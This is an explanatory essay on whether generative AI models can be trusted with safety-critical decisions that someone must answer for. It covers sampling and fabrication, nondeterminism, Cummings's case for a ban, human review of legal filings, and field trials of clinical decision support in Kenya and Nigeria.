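# Whether generative AI models can be trusted with safety-critical decisions for which someone must be accountable

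## Generative models, safety-critical decisions and accountability

Generative models produce text, images or other content by sampling from probabilities learned from very large collections of examples. The most widely used are large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They write fluently on almost any subject, including medicine and law, but some of what they write is false. A false sentence in a draft email does little harm. The dispute is about whether to trust them with decisions in which an error can injure, ruin or kill somebody, and for which a person or an institution is accountable.

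People often confuse whether a model is accurate enough with whether anyone is accountable for its errors. A surgeon with a mediocre record can be fully accountable, while a patient injured by a very accurate machine can be left with nobody to question.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its vocabulary typically holds 50,000 to 200,000 of them, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for researchers outside computer science. The model calculates a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given the text so far. In Barolo's example, the text so far is "The study found that", and a model might give "participants" 8%, "women" 6%, "students" 3%, and smaller shares to thousands of other tokens. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text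 until it picks a token that marks the end.

Most systems pick each token at random according to its probability, because always taking the most likely one makes text repetitive. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities. The software in effect raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. "Participants" is 2.7 times as likely as "students" at τ = 1, about 7 times as likely at 0.5, and only 1.6 times as likely at 2. No token's probability falls to zero this way. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) calculates the effect on a long answer. If each draw has a 3% chance of landing on an implausible token, the chance of at least one in 500 tokens is 1 − (1 − 0.03)^500, which is practically 1, and the model conditions everything afterwards on the bad token.

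Developers therefore often exclude the least likely tokens, for instance by sampling only from the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. This gets rid of nonsense words but does much less to prevent a wrong drug dose, because "50 mg" and "500 mg" are both ordinary ways to continue a sentence. Turning off the randomness altogether makes the answer repeatable but doesn't make it correct.

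The probabilities come from pretraining. Developers feed the model trillions of tokens from web pages, books and computer code. At each position the model predicts the next token, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (billions of numbers) so that the model would have given a higher probability to the token that came next. Nothing in this procedure checks whether a sentence is true. The data also stop at a cutoff date. For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, that date was September 30, 2024.

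After pretraining, a model only continues text, so it continues an instruction like any other passage. Developers then train it on examples of instructions with good responses. Next, they usually collect human rankings of different answers to the same prompt, train a second network to predict those rankings, and adjust the model to produce answers that this network scores highly. A more recent method rewards correct results on tasks that a computer can check, such as mathematics and code. Models trained this way write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer.

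On its own, a model can only produce text. To let it act, a developer gives it a list of tools, and the model generates a structured request that names a tool and its inputs. The surrounding program executes the request and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. A system that repeats this loop to pursue a goal is called an agent. If one of the tools is a hospital's ordering system, an error in the model's text can result in a wrong order.

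### Fabrication and other errors

Researchers usually call a plausible false statement presented as fact a "hallucination". The word suggests disturbed perception, which is not what happens in a language model, so "fabrication" fits better and is the term used from here on. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, treat such falsehoods as a special case of the errors that models make. In their simplest example, they asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for the first author's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the birthday is in autumn. When they asked for the title of the same author's dissertation, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama each gave a different title and year, all wrong. Each answer had the form and precision of a correct one.

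Published hallucination rates depend on how hallucination is defined. *Large Language Models Hallucination*, a survey by Alansari and Luqman (2025), also counts text that no supplied source supports, even if it is true. *HAD* (2025), which presents a hallucination detector, distinguishes recalling a real fact wrongly from inventing something that never existed. Here, "fabrication" covers both of those errors but not true statements that lack support.

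Checking references will not catch errors in which a model has its facts right but reasons badly from them. *User Beware* (Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Claude had to propose a dose of the antibiotic meropenem for a 10 kg toddler on a blood-filtering machine. Claude correctly calculated how fast the machine would clear fluid, but then recommended 320–400 mg a day, where the literature supports 800–1,200 mg. It also made a tenfold error when converting its own figure to an hourly dose.

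It would also miss an omission, such as recommending a dose that suits most adults without mentioning this patient's kidneys. It could miss outdated advice too, because the advice was once true and its source is real. An agent can also do harm without stating anything false. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, cites an agent that exposed a user's private image by sending it to an outside tool.

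### What makes a decision safety-critical

*Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* (Cummings, 2025) defines a safety-critical system as one that can directly or indirectly cause human injury or death. IEEE's *Safety Critical* also includes systems that can seriously damage property or the environment, and notes that developers of safety-critical systems must provide special evidence of reliability before deployment. Decisions about loans or lawsuits fall outside Cummings's narrower definition, but they can ruin a person and raise many of the same questions.

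The risk of a wrong decision depends on both how severe the harm could be and whether someone can still correct the error. A wrong dose on a screen has not yet harmed anyone, and a pharmacist can still stop a wrong order. Once the drug is in the patient's blood, nobody can undo that dose, although a blood test may show the problem in time to change the next one.

Human supervisors also need time to correct errors, or they are no safeguard. Cummings recounts how the US Air Force lost an MQ-9 drone in 2023 after a Russian jet dumped fuel on it and damaged its propeller. People were supervising the drone remotely, but delays kept them from intervening. No generative model was involved, but the case is relevant to any system that relies on a human supervisor.

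Alexander (2026) concludes in *Managing the risks of genAI through a safety-critical lens* that care should grow with risk. Generating a stock picture needs hardly any care. Summarising medical investigations needs a wider system that anticipates failures and monitors for them. If a model controlled treatment directly, Alexander warns, engineers would lack nearly all the assurances they normally rely on in safety-critical software.

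### What accountability requires

The standard definition of accountability comes from public administration. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) describes it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or a professional body. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Publishing information is not enough, because no particular forum has to examine it. Bovens prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because an ombudsman often secures redress without the power to punish.

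Accountability for a decision that a model has shaped calls for an identifiable person who made the decision and reasons that others can examine. It also calls for a record of what the model produced and what the person did with it, a way for those affected to contest the result, and consequences if the answer is inadequate. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) directs the forum's questions to a responsible party behind the system.

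If the forum asks a model to explain its answer afterwards, the explanation is newly generated text. It may be useful, but it is weak evidence of how the model produced the first answer. When Hambrick and colleagues asked each chatbot how it had reached its dose, the dose sometimes changed in the reply.

A human signature is not enough to ensure accountability either. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) requires that whoever authorises an action can see the relevant uncertainty and has a real opportunity to change or refuse the action. Otherwise, a system's recommendation can take effect by default even though a person has signed it. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) warns that if the public can question the official who used a system but not the developer whose priorities shaped it, the official's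 answer is a formality.

Responsibility, accountability and liability have different meanings. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) ties responsibility to obligations defined in advance and treats liability as the legal form of accountability, with penalties attached. A hospital pharmacist is responsible for checking doses, is accountable to a review board that asks why a check failed, and may or may not be liable in court. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) places blame after accountability, so the person in charge first owes an answer and is exposed to blame only if that answer is inadequate.

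### One tool, three deployments

Suppose a hospital has a tool built on a language model that proposes antibiotic doses for patients with failing kidneys. The kidneys clear many antibiotics from the blood, so in these patients a normal dose can build up to a toxic level, while too low a dose fails to cure the infection.

The task is hard for general chatbots. Hambrick and colleagues put three such cases to the free versions of six systems between July and September 2025. On average, 63% of the recommendations agreed with the literature, ranging from 28% to 94% across systems. When the same person repeated the same question, the highest recommended daily dose was up to eleven times the lowest. Experts often give ranges for such patients, but a spread that wide is well beyond expert disagreement. The models tested are more than a year old.

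In the simplest deployment, a doctor types a question about a case into the tool, compares the reply with a reference work and writes the order. An error delays the doctor by a few minutes if they notice it, and reaches the patient only if they adopt it. The doctor is clearly accountable for the dose. The weakness is that the exchange may never be recorded in the patient's file.

In the second deployment, the tool reads the file and recommends a dose, and a doctor signs. *Large Language Model–Based Clinical Decision Support for Antibiotic Selection and Dose Recommendation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind for pneumonia. It retrieves similar past cases and guideline passages, applies rules written by clinicians, and shows its evidence to the doctor, who makes the final decision. On records of 98 patients from a second hospital, its choices of drug and dose scored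 about 85% on a measure of overlap with regimens set by two physicians. The test used past records, so it did not measure how carefully busy doctors would check the recommendations. Their checking is the central issue in this deployment because people tend to accept automated advice without enough scrutiny (automation bias). The doctor is accountable for signing, but the hospital that chose the tool and the company that built it also have decisions to account for.

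In the third case, the tool acts as an agent and orders the drug itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that agents' failures can do more harm because people have fewer chances to intervene. No doctor decided on this dose for this patient, so accountability falls on the people who approved the delegation, set its limits and were supposed to monitor it. They can justify the policy more easily than the individual dose.

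Suppose the tool proposes 500 doses a day and one in a thousand is dangerous, or one every two days on average. If doctors catch nine in ten of the dangerous doses, one gets past them about every 20 days. If months of good proposals have dulled their attention and they catch only half, one gets past them every four days. If the tool orders doses directly and nothing downstream stops the errors, a dangerous dose gets through every two days. A better model would make these errors rarer in all three cases, and poor checking can waste much of the benefit of having a doctor there.

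There are three main positions on how far hospitals, and others with comparable decisions to make, should rely on generative models. The first is to keep them out of safety-critical decisions, at least until their fabrications can be reliably predicted. The second is to let a model advise, provided that a person with the knowledge, time and power to reject its advice makes the decision and answers for it. The third is to compare a model's measured results with those of the available alternatives, and let it decide where it does better and an identifiable body accepts the consequences.

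## The case for keeping generative models out

Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, makes the fullest argument for the first position in the 2025 paper that supplied the definition of "safety-critical" above. Cummings wants governments and other organisations to prohibit generative AI from controlling, directing or guiding any weapon, and considers it unready even to assist the operator. Nearly all of the paper is about weapons, but Cummings extends the conclusion to every safety-critical system, which under the paper's definition would include a hospital's dosing tool.

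### Cummings's argument

Cummings sorts what an autonomous system must be able to do into four levels of reasoning. A drone needs skill to stay in balanced flight, which autopilots already provide. It needs rules to carry out a mission, such as photographing an area without leaving it. When no rule fits, it needs knowledge, the ability to form its own plan from incomplete information. When a Russian jet doused an MQ-9 with fuel, the drone had no rule for that event and could not work out an escape.

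The top level is expertise, for cases with no obvious solution and many unknowns. Cummings's example is an Iraqi plant that, during the 1991 Gulf War, had a sign in English saying it made baby milk. The United States bombed it and said the sign was a ruse and the plant made biological weapons. People still argue about whether it was a legitimate target. Someone deciding whether to bomb it would have to judge quickly what it had made before, whether the Iraqis could have converted it, and why the sign was in English.

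In Cummings's account, conventional automation and older machine learning handle skills and rules well. No current drone manages the two levels above these, which is why people supervise drones remotely. Some developers want to use a language model for those levels because its output resembles reasoning. Cummings argues that these models have not shown that they can reason under uncertainty, and that their fabrications add uncertainty to the situations that already have the most.

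A chart ranks systems by risk. Its vertical axis is safety criticality, or how likely a malfunction is to kill or severely injure somebody. Its horizontal axis is non-determinism, or how likely the system is to give different outputs for the same input. Robot vacuum cleaners are at the bottom because even an erratic one does little harm. Self-driving cars are near the top right, and generative AI in weapons is above them.

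Cummings also compares development times. Military drones took 30 years, from 1965 to the first deployment of the Predator in 1995, and commercial drones needed another eight years of development before US regulators allowed them into the national airspace. Self-driving cars had four years of military research and six of commercial research. Generative AI had no military phase and took six years to reach the market. Cummings thinks the long testing of drones exposed their weaknesses early, and that nobody has tested generative models in the same way.

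This comparison is suggestive at best. It covers three technologies, and Cummings grants that venture capital and computing power also sped up the later two. The six-year figure also depends on the starting point, which Cummings sets at a 2014 paper on generative adversarial networks, a different design from the transformers behind today's language models.

Cummings argues that the usual remedy for an unreliable machine, having a person check it, does not work for weapons. Operators who receive a lot of false information under time pressure become overloaded and tend to follow the machine's recommendation. A weapon also acts too fast for a remote supervisor to step in.

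The ban would end when two conditions are met. The first is having models that predict when a fabrication is likely and how large the error will be. Cummings wants a national research programme to develop them. Fabrication wouldn't have to end, which Cummings thinks is impossible. For example, if shadows in tunnels made a car's vision system detect objects that weren't there, the car could brighten its headlights in tunnels. The second condition is a science of testing and certifying neural networks, including physical test ranges where a system can meet rare situations under controlled conditions.

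### The evidence from GPT-4

Much of the evidence about reasoning concerns GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. In one study Cummings cites, GPT-4 planned successfully in about 12% of attempts. In another, it found a correct route through a grid 10.3% of the time, and 14.7% when the researchers helped it visualise the grid. Cummings chose GPT-4 because it was the most recent model with many published studies of its reasoning, not counting preprints. That standard is defensible, but in this field it means judging models that are already a generation or two old.

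Later models have surpassed these results. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 new planning problems, some requiring more than 1,000 steps, and checked every plan with a validation program. GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-4.1 solved 20, GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. The best conventional planning program solved 234. On the 45 problems closest to route planning, which involved deliveries by truck on a road network, GPT-4.1 solved 2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 30. When the researchers replaced every meaningful name with a random string, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 problems, so it was not relying only on familiar words.

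So the argument can no longer rest on the premise that generative AI cannot plan. But the new results don't show that models have reached Cummings's upper levels, because each problem states all the facts and the goal exactly, so the model never has to judge, for example, whether a sign is a ruse. Corrêa and colleagues also point out that a language model can output an invalid plan, whereas a conventional planner never does. A program caught the invalid plans in the experiment, but no such program exists for deciding what a factory makes.

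### Are neural networks inherently non-deterministic?

A trained neural network with fixed parameters computes the same probabilities from the same text, provided the arithmetic is the same. Randomness in the output comes from the sampling step, which an operator can switch off by setting the temperature to zero. Cummings's claim that neural networks give different outputs every time they run, even on the same input, is therefore wrong if taken literally. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, likewise call it "imprecise" to describe such models as inherently stochastic.

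In practice, answers still vary with the randomness off. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent a large open model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 2025). All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City", and the wording varied further after that.

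Rounding can cause a model to answer the same prompt differently. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,230 gives 1,234, which it rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240, so the total depends on the order of the additions. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects that order, so one user's result depends slightly on how busy the service is. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that a difference in the last digit is enough to change the chosen token when two candidates are nearly tied. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a small demonstration in which a model's answer to a prompt run in a batch of 8 identical copies differed, from the 58th token, from its answer to the prompt run alone. Batches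 of 32 and 128 made no difference.

Engineers can remove this variation. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that the order of additions stays the same for any batch size, and all 1,000 answers then came out identical. The change made the model slower. On a smaller model, a test job took 42 seconds instead of 26. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes another method, LLM-42, which enforces repeatability only for the requests that need it and so causes correspondingly less slowdown. A hospital could in principle have reproducible dosing advice without slowing down other requests.

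Agents are harder to make repeatable, because a web page or patient database they use can change even when the model's arithmetic is fixed. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran agents five times on each task, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another run, and the newest models were not reliably more consistent. Some of that variation may come from ordinary sampling, since reasoning models don't let users set the temperature.

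Cummings is therefore right that most systems vary as people now run them, but the variation is not inherent. If the chart's horizontal axis measures repeatability, an engineer could move a generative weapon from the zone of significant risk to the zone of moderate risk just by fixing the order in which a chip adds numbers, even though the weapon would be no better at telling a truck from a tank. Cummings mentions that the axis could use estimates of uncertainty instead, which makes more sense.

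### Why a repeatable answer can still be wrong

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 60% to a toxic dose and 40% to the correct one. With sampling, ten runs would produce the correct dose about four times, and the disagreement might alert a pharmacist. Without sampling, the model always picks the more probable answer, so all ten runs would produce the toxic dose.

Sampling a model repeatedly often fails to expose its errors, because the model can give the same wrong answer each time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for questions on which a model's wrong answer kept the same meaning across 15 random samples. In the Qwen and Llama families, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples than smaller models did, but at least as many that stayed constant. A detector that relies on disagreement between samples was good at finding the varying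 errors but performed at about chance on the constant ones. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) found much the same in small models, where over 68% of one class of confident errors persisted through ten resamplings.

*Confidently Wrong* (2026) asked three small models each of its questions about company finances eight times. The most accurate, Qwen3-8B, gave the same wrong answer all eight times on 19% of the questions, which accounted for nearly two thirds of its errors. The least accurate did so on 5%. Some of this consistency is superficial. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) shuffled the options in a multiple-choice science test, and GPT-4.1's majority answer kept the same content in only 56% of cases. In the others, the model had partly been favouring a position on the list.

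Repeatability is still useful because investigators can rerun a disputed case, which helps whoever must account for it, and because a test result stays valid for the exact input tested. But the next patient's file will be different, and a deterministic model can respond very differently to a small change. Rabanser and colleagues reworded each task in five equivalent ways and found that this affected some models much more than others, and that the latest models had improved only modestly.

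### Errors that nobody can foresee case by case

One premise of the case is that nobody can reliably predict which of a model's answers will be wrong, whether the model is GPT-4 or another, and whether or not it uses random sampling. Overall accuracy has risen a great deal, but someone using a particular answer needs to know whether that answer is right.

A model that is right on 90% of tasks and reports 90% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which answers are wrong. Assigning higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones is a separate ability, called discrimination. Rabanser and colleagues measured calibration and discrimination in 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Calibration improved noticeably. Discrimination generally improved on customer-service tasks, but not on more open-ended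 tasks involving web research, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

In other recent studies, generative models often reported high confidence in wrong answers. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) asked models from six laboratories to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Of the 167 wrong answers that included a rating, 120 (72%) were rated 80 or higher. A provisional re-marking of the answers lowers that share to about 50%, which is still far too high for anyone hoping to check only the low-confidence answers. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) found that confidence was usually somewhat lower for fabricated answers but often still high, and for one DeepSeek setting it was nearly the same for right and wrong answers.

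This finding applies to current methods and could change. Signals inside the network already do better than chance, and Tan and colleagues improved detection by having a second model from another family process the first one's answers, since different models seldom share constant errors. These methods do not yet provide the predictive models that Cummings asks for.

If a generative model's errors are unpredictable, nobody can safely check only the risky outputs, so an independent person or system has to check all of them. Where that is impossible, as in a weapon engagement lasting seconds, the premise supports excluding the model. But a pharmacist who has an hour before the next infusion can check every dose. The paper's weakest step is therefore its extension from weapons to all safety-critical systems, for which Cummings gives little argument. Cummings also makes a milder claim, that without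 predictive models such systems will never move beyond human supervision, which would leave room for supervised use in slower work.

### The objection that systems mature only in use

Cummings reports the main opposing view, that a ban holds back useful technology and that neural networks cannot mature without exposure to the real world. Developers learned how often self-driving cars brake for objects that do not exist, a problem called phantom braking, only by collecting data on real roads. Cummings agrees that simulation alone would probably never make a generative system fit for deployment, and proposes the test ranges as a solution.

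The ranges would help, but they mostly reveal failures that somebody thought to stage, and phantom braking might not have been among them. Hospitals can get realistic exposure more easily by running a tool on real patients' records without acting on its output, much as Zhang and colleagues did with 98 past cases of pneumonia. This doesn't show how doctors would respond to the advice, but it lets developers find many errors before anyone is hurt. The choice between a ban and experimenting on the public is therefore less stark for medicine than for weapons.

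### How far others go

Others share much of Cummings's worry but stop short of a general ban. Rob Alexander, of the Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York, wrote in May 2026 that using generative AI to control medical treatment, or to turn spoken instructions into a car's movements, "could be extremely dangerous". Alexander wants laboratory research, standards shared across industries and specialised safety analyses before the models are given direct control, and thinks this should take a long time, but accepts lesser uses with safeguards. In the same statement, Alexander urges great caution about using the models in safety engineering itself, for instance to list a system's hazards. That exercise is valuable because of what engineers learn by doing it, and nobody can tell from the finished list whether they learned anything.

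In December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries, led by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, published guidance on using AI in the systems that run dams, water treatment and similar plants. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) says that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these systems, citing unreliability and fabrication. The guidance is voluntary. It allows AI recommendations to support operators' decisions, and advises limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop. It treats predictive machine learning, which already runs in some industrial controllers, separately from language models.

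Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, add a reason for caution that grows stronger as models improve. Organisations seldom adopt an obviously broken system, but they come to trust one routinely when it is nearly always right, and its severe failures may be too rare to correct that trust. Kasneci and Kasneci would still let a model propose actions, but a separate mechanism outside it would decide whether to authorise them, and anything high-risk would need independent verification. This addresses the problem of unforeseeable errors without a ban, but only where an independent check exists and can finish in time.

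## The case for a model that advises while a person decides

Under the second position, a model may draft a prescription, a legal brief or a treatment plan, but a qualified person checks the draft, corrects it and signs it. That person remains accountable, so a doctor still answers to a medical board and a lawyer to a court, much as they would if a junior colleague had written the draft. Because the person checks every output and not only the doubtful ones, they can also catch errors that nobody could foresee case by case. Laws that require human review rest on the same reasoning.

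This argument depends on reviewers catching most of the model's errors. If they don't, patients will still get wrong doses, even though a signature identifies who is to blame.

### Where checking is cheap

Human review makes most sense when checking a draft takes much less work than producing it. A lawyer may need hours to find a precedent for an unusual argument, but only a minute or so to look up whether a cited case exists. The Free Law Project offers free tools that compare citations with real court records. But *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) points out that AI's legal mistakes also include arguments that harm the client without anyone noticing. Looking up the citations won't reveal those, so a lawyer has to think the argument through again, which is much of the work the draft was supposed to save.

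*For the record*, a review of voice technology in health care, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. That is probably close to the best case, because transcription is among the easier things to check in medicine. The reviewer can often compare the note with a recording or a fresh memory. Omissions may still be harder to spot than wrong statements, since the reviewer has to notice that something is missing.

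Checking also takes time. In a simulation covered by the same review, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note, so they saved time only if writing the note would have taken longer. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. In live pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts, edited nearly all of those they used, and did not consistently save time, although many felt less burdened.

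A diagnosis is much harder to check. To find out whether a child's cough is pneumonia, a doctor has to examine the child, which is most of the work of making the diagnosis. Reading the model's explanation is quicker, but it mainly tests whether the explanation is plausible, and a fabricated one usually is too.

### Invented citations in signed documents

Human review should work for legal citations if it works anywhere, because checking them takes little effort, a named professional signs the document, and courts can punish that person. In 2023, in *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. The software developer Simon Willison hoped at the time that the story would keep other lawyers from making the same mistake. Two years later, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, Willison (2025) called that hope naive.

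Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher at HEC Paris, maintains the fullest record, a public database called *AI Hallucination Cases*. With a few exceptions, it lists decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on fabricated material, usually false citations. It held 129 cases from 12 countries in late May 2025 (The Decoder, *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*, 2025), 1,545 cases on 4 June 2026 (TinyApps, *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026), and 2,184 by 10 October 2026, of which 1,492 were in the United States (the software vendor Vaquill, 2026). Charlotin was adding about one case a day in May 2025 and about five a day between June and October 2026.

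These numbers don't show how often human review fails, because nobody knows how many filings people wrote with a model's help. To take two made-up totals for the period, 2,184 bad filings would be about 2% of 100,000 but about 0.02% of ten million. The database also leaves out false citations that no court noticed, and Charlotin states that it does not track the wider use of AI in filings. The growth could come from more people using the models, from courts looking harder, or from worse checking. Use has grown. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

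Most of the cases also involve people representing themselves, with no qualified person reviewing the text, so only the cases with lawyers directly test the position. Those cases show that a person can be held accountable even when checking fails. In one case in AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), the judge wrote that ignorance of AI's risks was "no longer an excuse", fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered a three-hour course. The court knew whom to question, but the false material had already reached it. A New York judge, Linda Kevins, warned in January 2026 that such mistakes also waste the opposing party's and the court's time and money.

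Consultants have made the same mistake. In 2025, Deloitte refunded part of its fee to the Australian government for a report that contained invented references. The firm had put its name to the report, but its own review had not removed the invented references.

In most of these cases, probably nobody looked up the reference, since almost anyone who did would have found that it didn't exist. Firms can easily fix this by running every document through a citation checker before anyone signs it. Courts also have an advantage over clinics, because an opposing lawyer has more reason to look for false citations than anyone has to look for mistakes in a patient's file.

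### What happened in clinics

The largest field studies come from Penda Health, which runs 16 primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi. Patients there mostly see clinical officers, who are not doctors but have three years of academic training and a supervised internship year. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to review the patient's record as the clinician fills it in. Each time the clinician finishes a field such as the diagnosis, the tool shows a green, yellow or red light. The clinician must acknowledge a red light before continuing but may overrule it.

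This reverses the roles in the law office, because the clinician writes the draft and the model checks it. But the clinician still has to tell good advice from bad, and Penda's experience provides some evidence about whether people can do that.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared nearly 40,000 visits at 15 of the clinics. Penda had randomly given about half the clinicians at each clinic access to the tool. A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know that the study involved AI, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. During the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The study's figures imply that the raters found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. That is a worthwhile improvement, but treatment errors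 were still common among clinicians who had the tool.

Penda staff and OpenAI employees wrote the study together, and OpenAI paid for it. A bigger problem is that the physicians rated notes and never saw the patients. The tool prompted clinicians to write fuller notes, so some of the apparent improvement may have been in the notes and not in the care. Raters also often disagreed. When two of them judged whether the same visit contained an error, their agreement scored between 0.22 and 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When Penda telephoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the tool were not feeling better, against 4.3% of the others. This difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients gave no answer. Clinicians with the tool also spent longer on visits, a median of 16 minutes against 13 without it.

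A randomised trial that began days after this study ended measured patient outcomes directly. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) followed 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers for two weeks. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. The two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics, and after the researchers adjusted for clinic and clinician, the estimate favoured the tool, but the difference could still have been due to chance. They put the true effect between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. Treatment failed less often than they had expected, which made a modest benefit hard to detect. Expert reviewers again preferred the notes and treatment plans of clinicians who had the tool, and found no serious harm caused by it.

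The tool has helped some patients. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a Penda clinician, credits it with catching a child's illness and believes the child would otherwise have gone home undiagnosed. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis and started the child on medication, and the child may need surgery. If such cases are rare, they would barely change an average over thousands of patients with coughs and fevers. The trial was also too small to reveal rare harms.

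So advice probably improved the records and may have improved care slightly. The results are worse for how well clinicians filtered the advice. In the trial, an expert panel examined 1,000 red alerts and judged 918 safe and appropriate, 42 unsafe or inappropriate, and 40 in between. Clinicians followed 195 of the alerts fully, 573 partly and 232 not at all. The panel considered 716 of these decisions unjustified. At least 634 of those concerned advice that the panel had rated safe, so the usual mistake was to neglect good advice.

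Clinicians using an earlier version of the tool often made the opposite mistake and accepted harmful advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026) reports a physician review of 1,469 records from July to September 2024. The model had given actively harmful advice in 115 encounters, and in 67 of them the advice ended up in the final record. Clinicians therefore kept about 42% of it out of the record, but they may not have recognized all of that advice as harmful. In 62% of all encounters, the clinician changed nothing after seeing the model's response, so some of the harmful advice may have been left out only because the clinician ignored the tool. The model had fabricated something in only 50 encounters, so most of the harmful advice must have been wrong in some other way. But the tool also helped clinicians fully remove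 a risk from their own notes in 118 encounters.

Penda's own staff had earlier audited 100 random cases from that version and rated none of the advice as harmful. At the physicians' rate, they would have found about eight harmful cases. A gap that large is unlikely to be chance, and probably means the two groups applied different standards.

### When a doctor examined the same patients

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports a study at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, that avoided the problem of judging care from notes. Twenty-one community health workers saw patients, wrote a plan for each, and revised it after receiving a language model's comments. A doctor then examined and treated the same patient, and later rated both plans without knowing which was which. The workers' plans did not affect anyone's treatment.

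The workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, and said in 95% of encounters that the model had helped them provide better care. The doctors saw little or no improvement. They found an error in 64% of the original plans and in nearly as many of the revised ones. The revised plans were slightly less likely to omit a needed drug, but they also included more useless tests.

The model made 3.75 recommendations per patient. Its recommendations on tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move the plan away from the doctor's decision as towards it. The workers followed about a third of the recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the helpful ones. They had been told the model could be wrong, but they reported an error in 0.5% of encounters, perhaps because each report meant extra paperwork.

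Academic physicians also compared the plans on paper for 59 of the patients, chosen mostly because the doctors' ratings were extreme, and clearly preferred the revised plans. They may have been right, since they had more training than the clinic doctors and seem to have valued treating high blood pressure early more than those doctors did. But the treating doctors knew the patients, and the disagreement is a reason to discount the improvement that Korom and colleagues found from notes alone.

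I would not carry these figures straight over to a teaching hospital.

The clinical officers and health workers had less training than doctors, and the models used in Kenya date from 2024. But experiments with fully qualified doctors have had broadly similar results.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

The field studies examined errors the model made on its own, while *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan that used deliberate errors. Between June and August 2025, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could choose to consult GPT-4o's recommendations. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate a model's output critically. For half of them, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

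Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed set scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. For the single most likely diagnosis, it was 18 points. Only half the cases contained errors, so the loss in those cases was presumably about twice as large. Using the advice was optional, but about 70% of participants in both groups did so, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician.

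The trial compared bad advice with good advice and had no group of doctors who received no advice. It therefore shows how much worse doctors do when a model misleads them, but not whether they would do better without a model.

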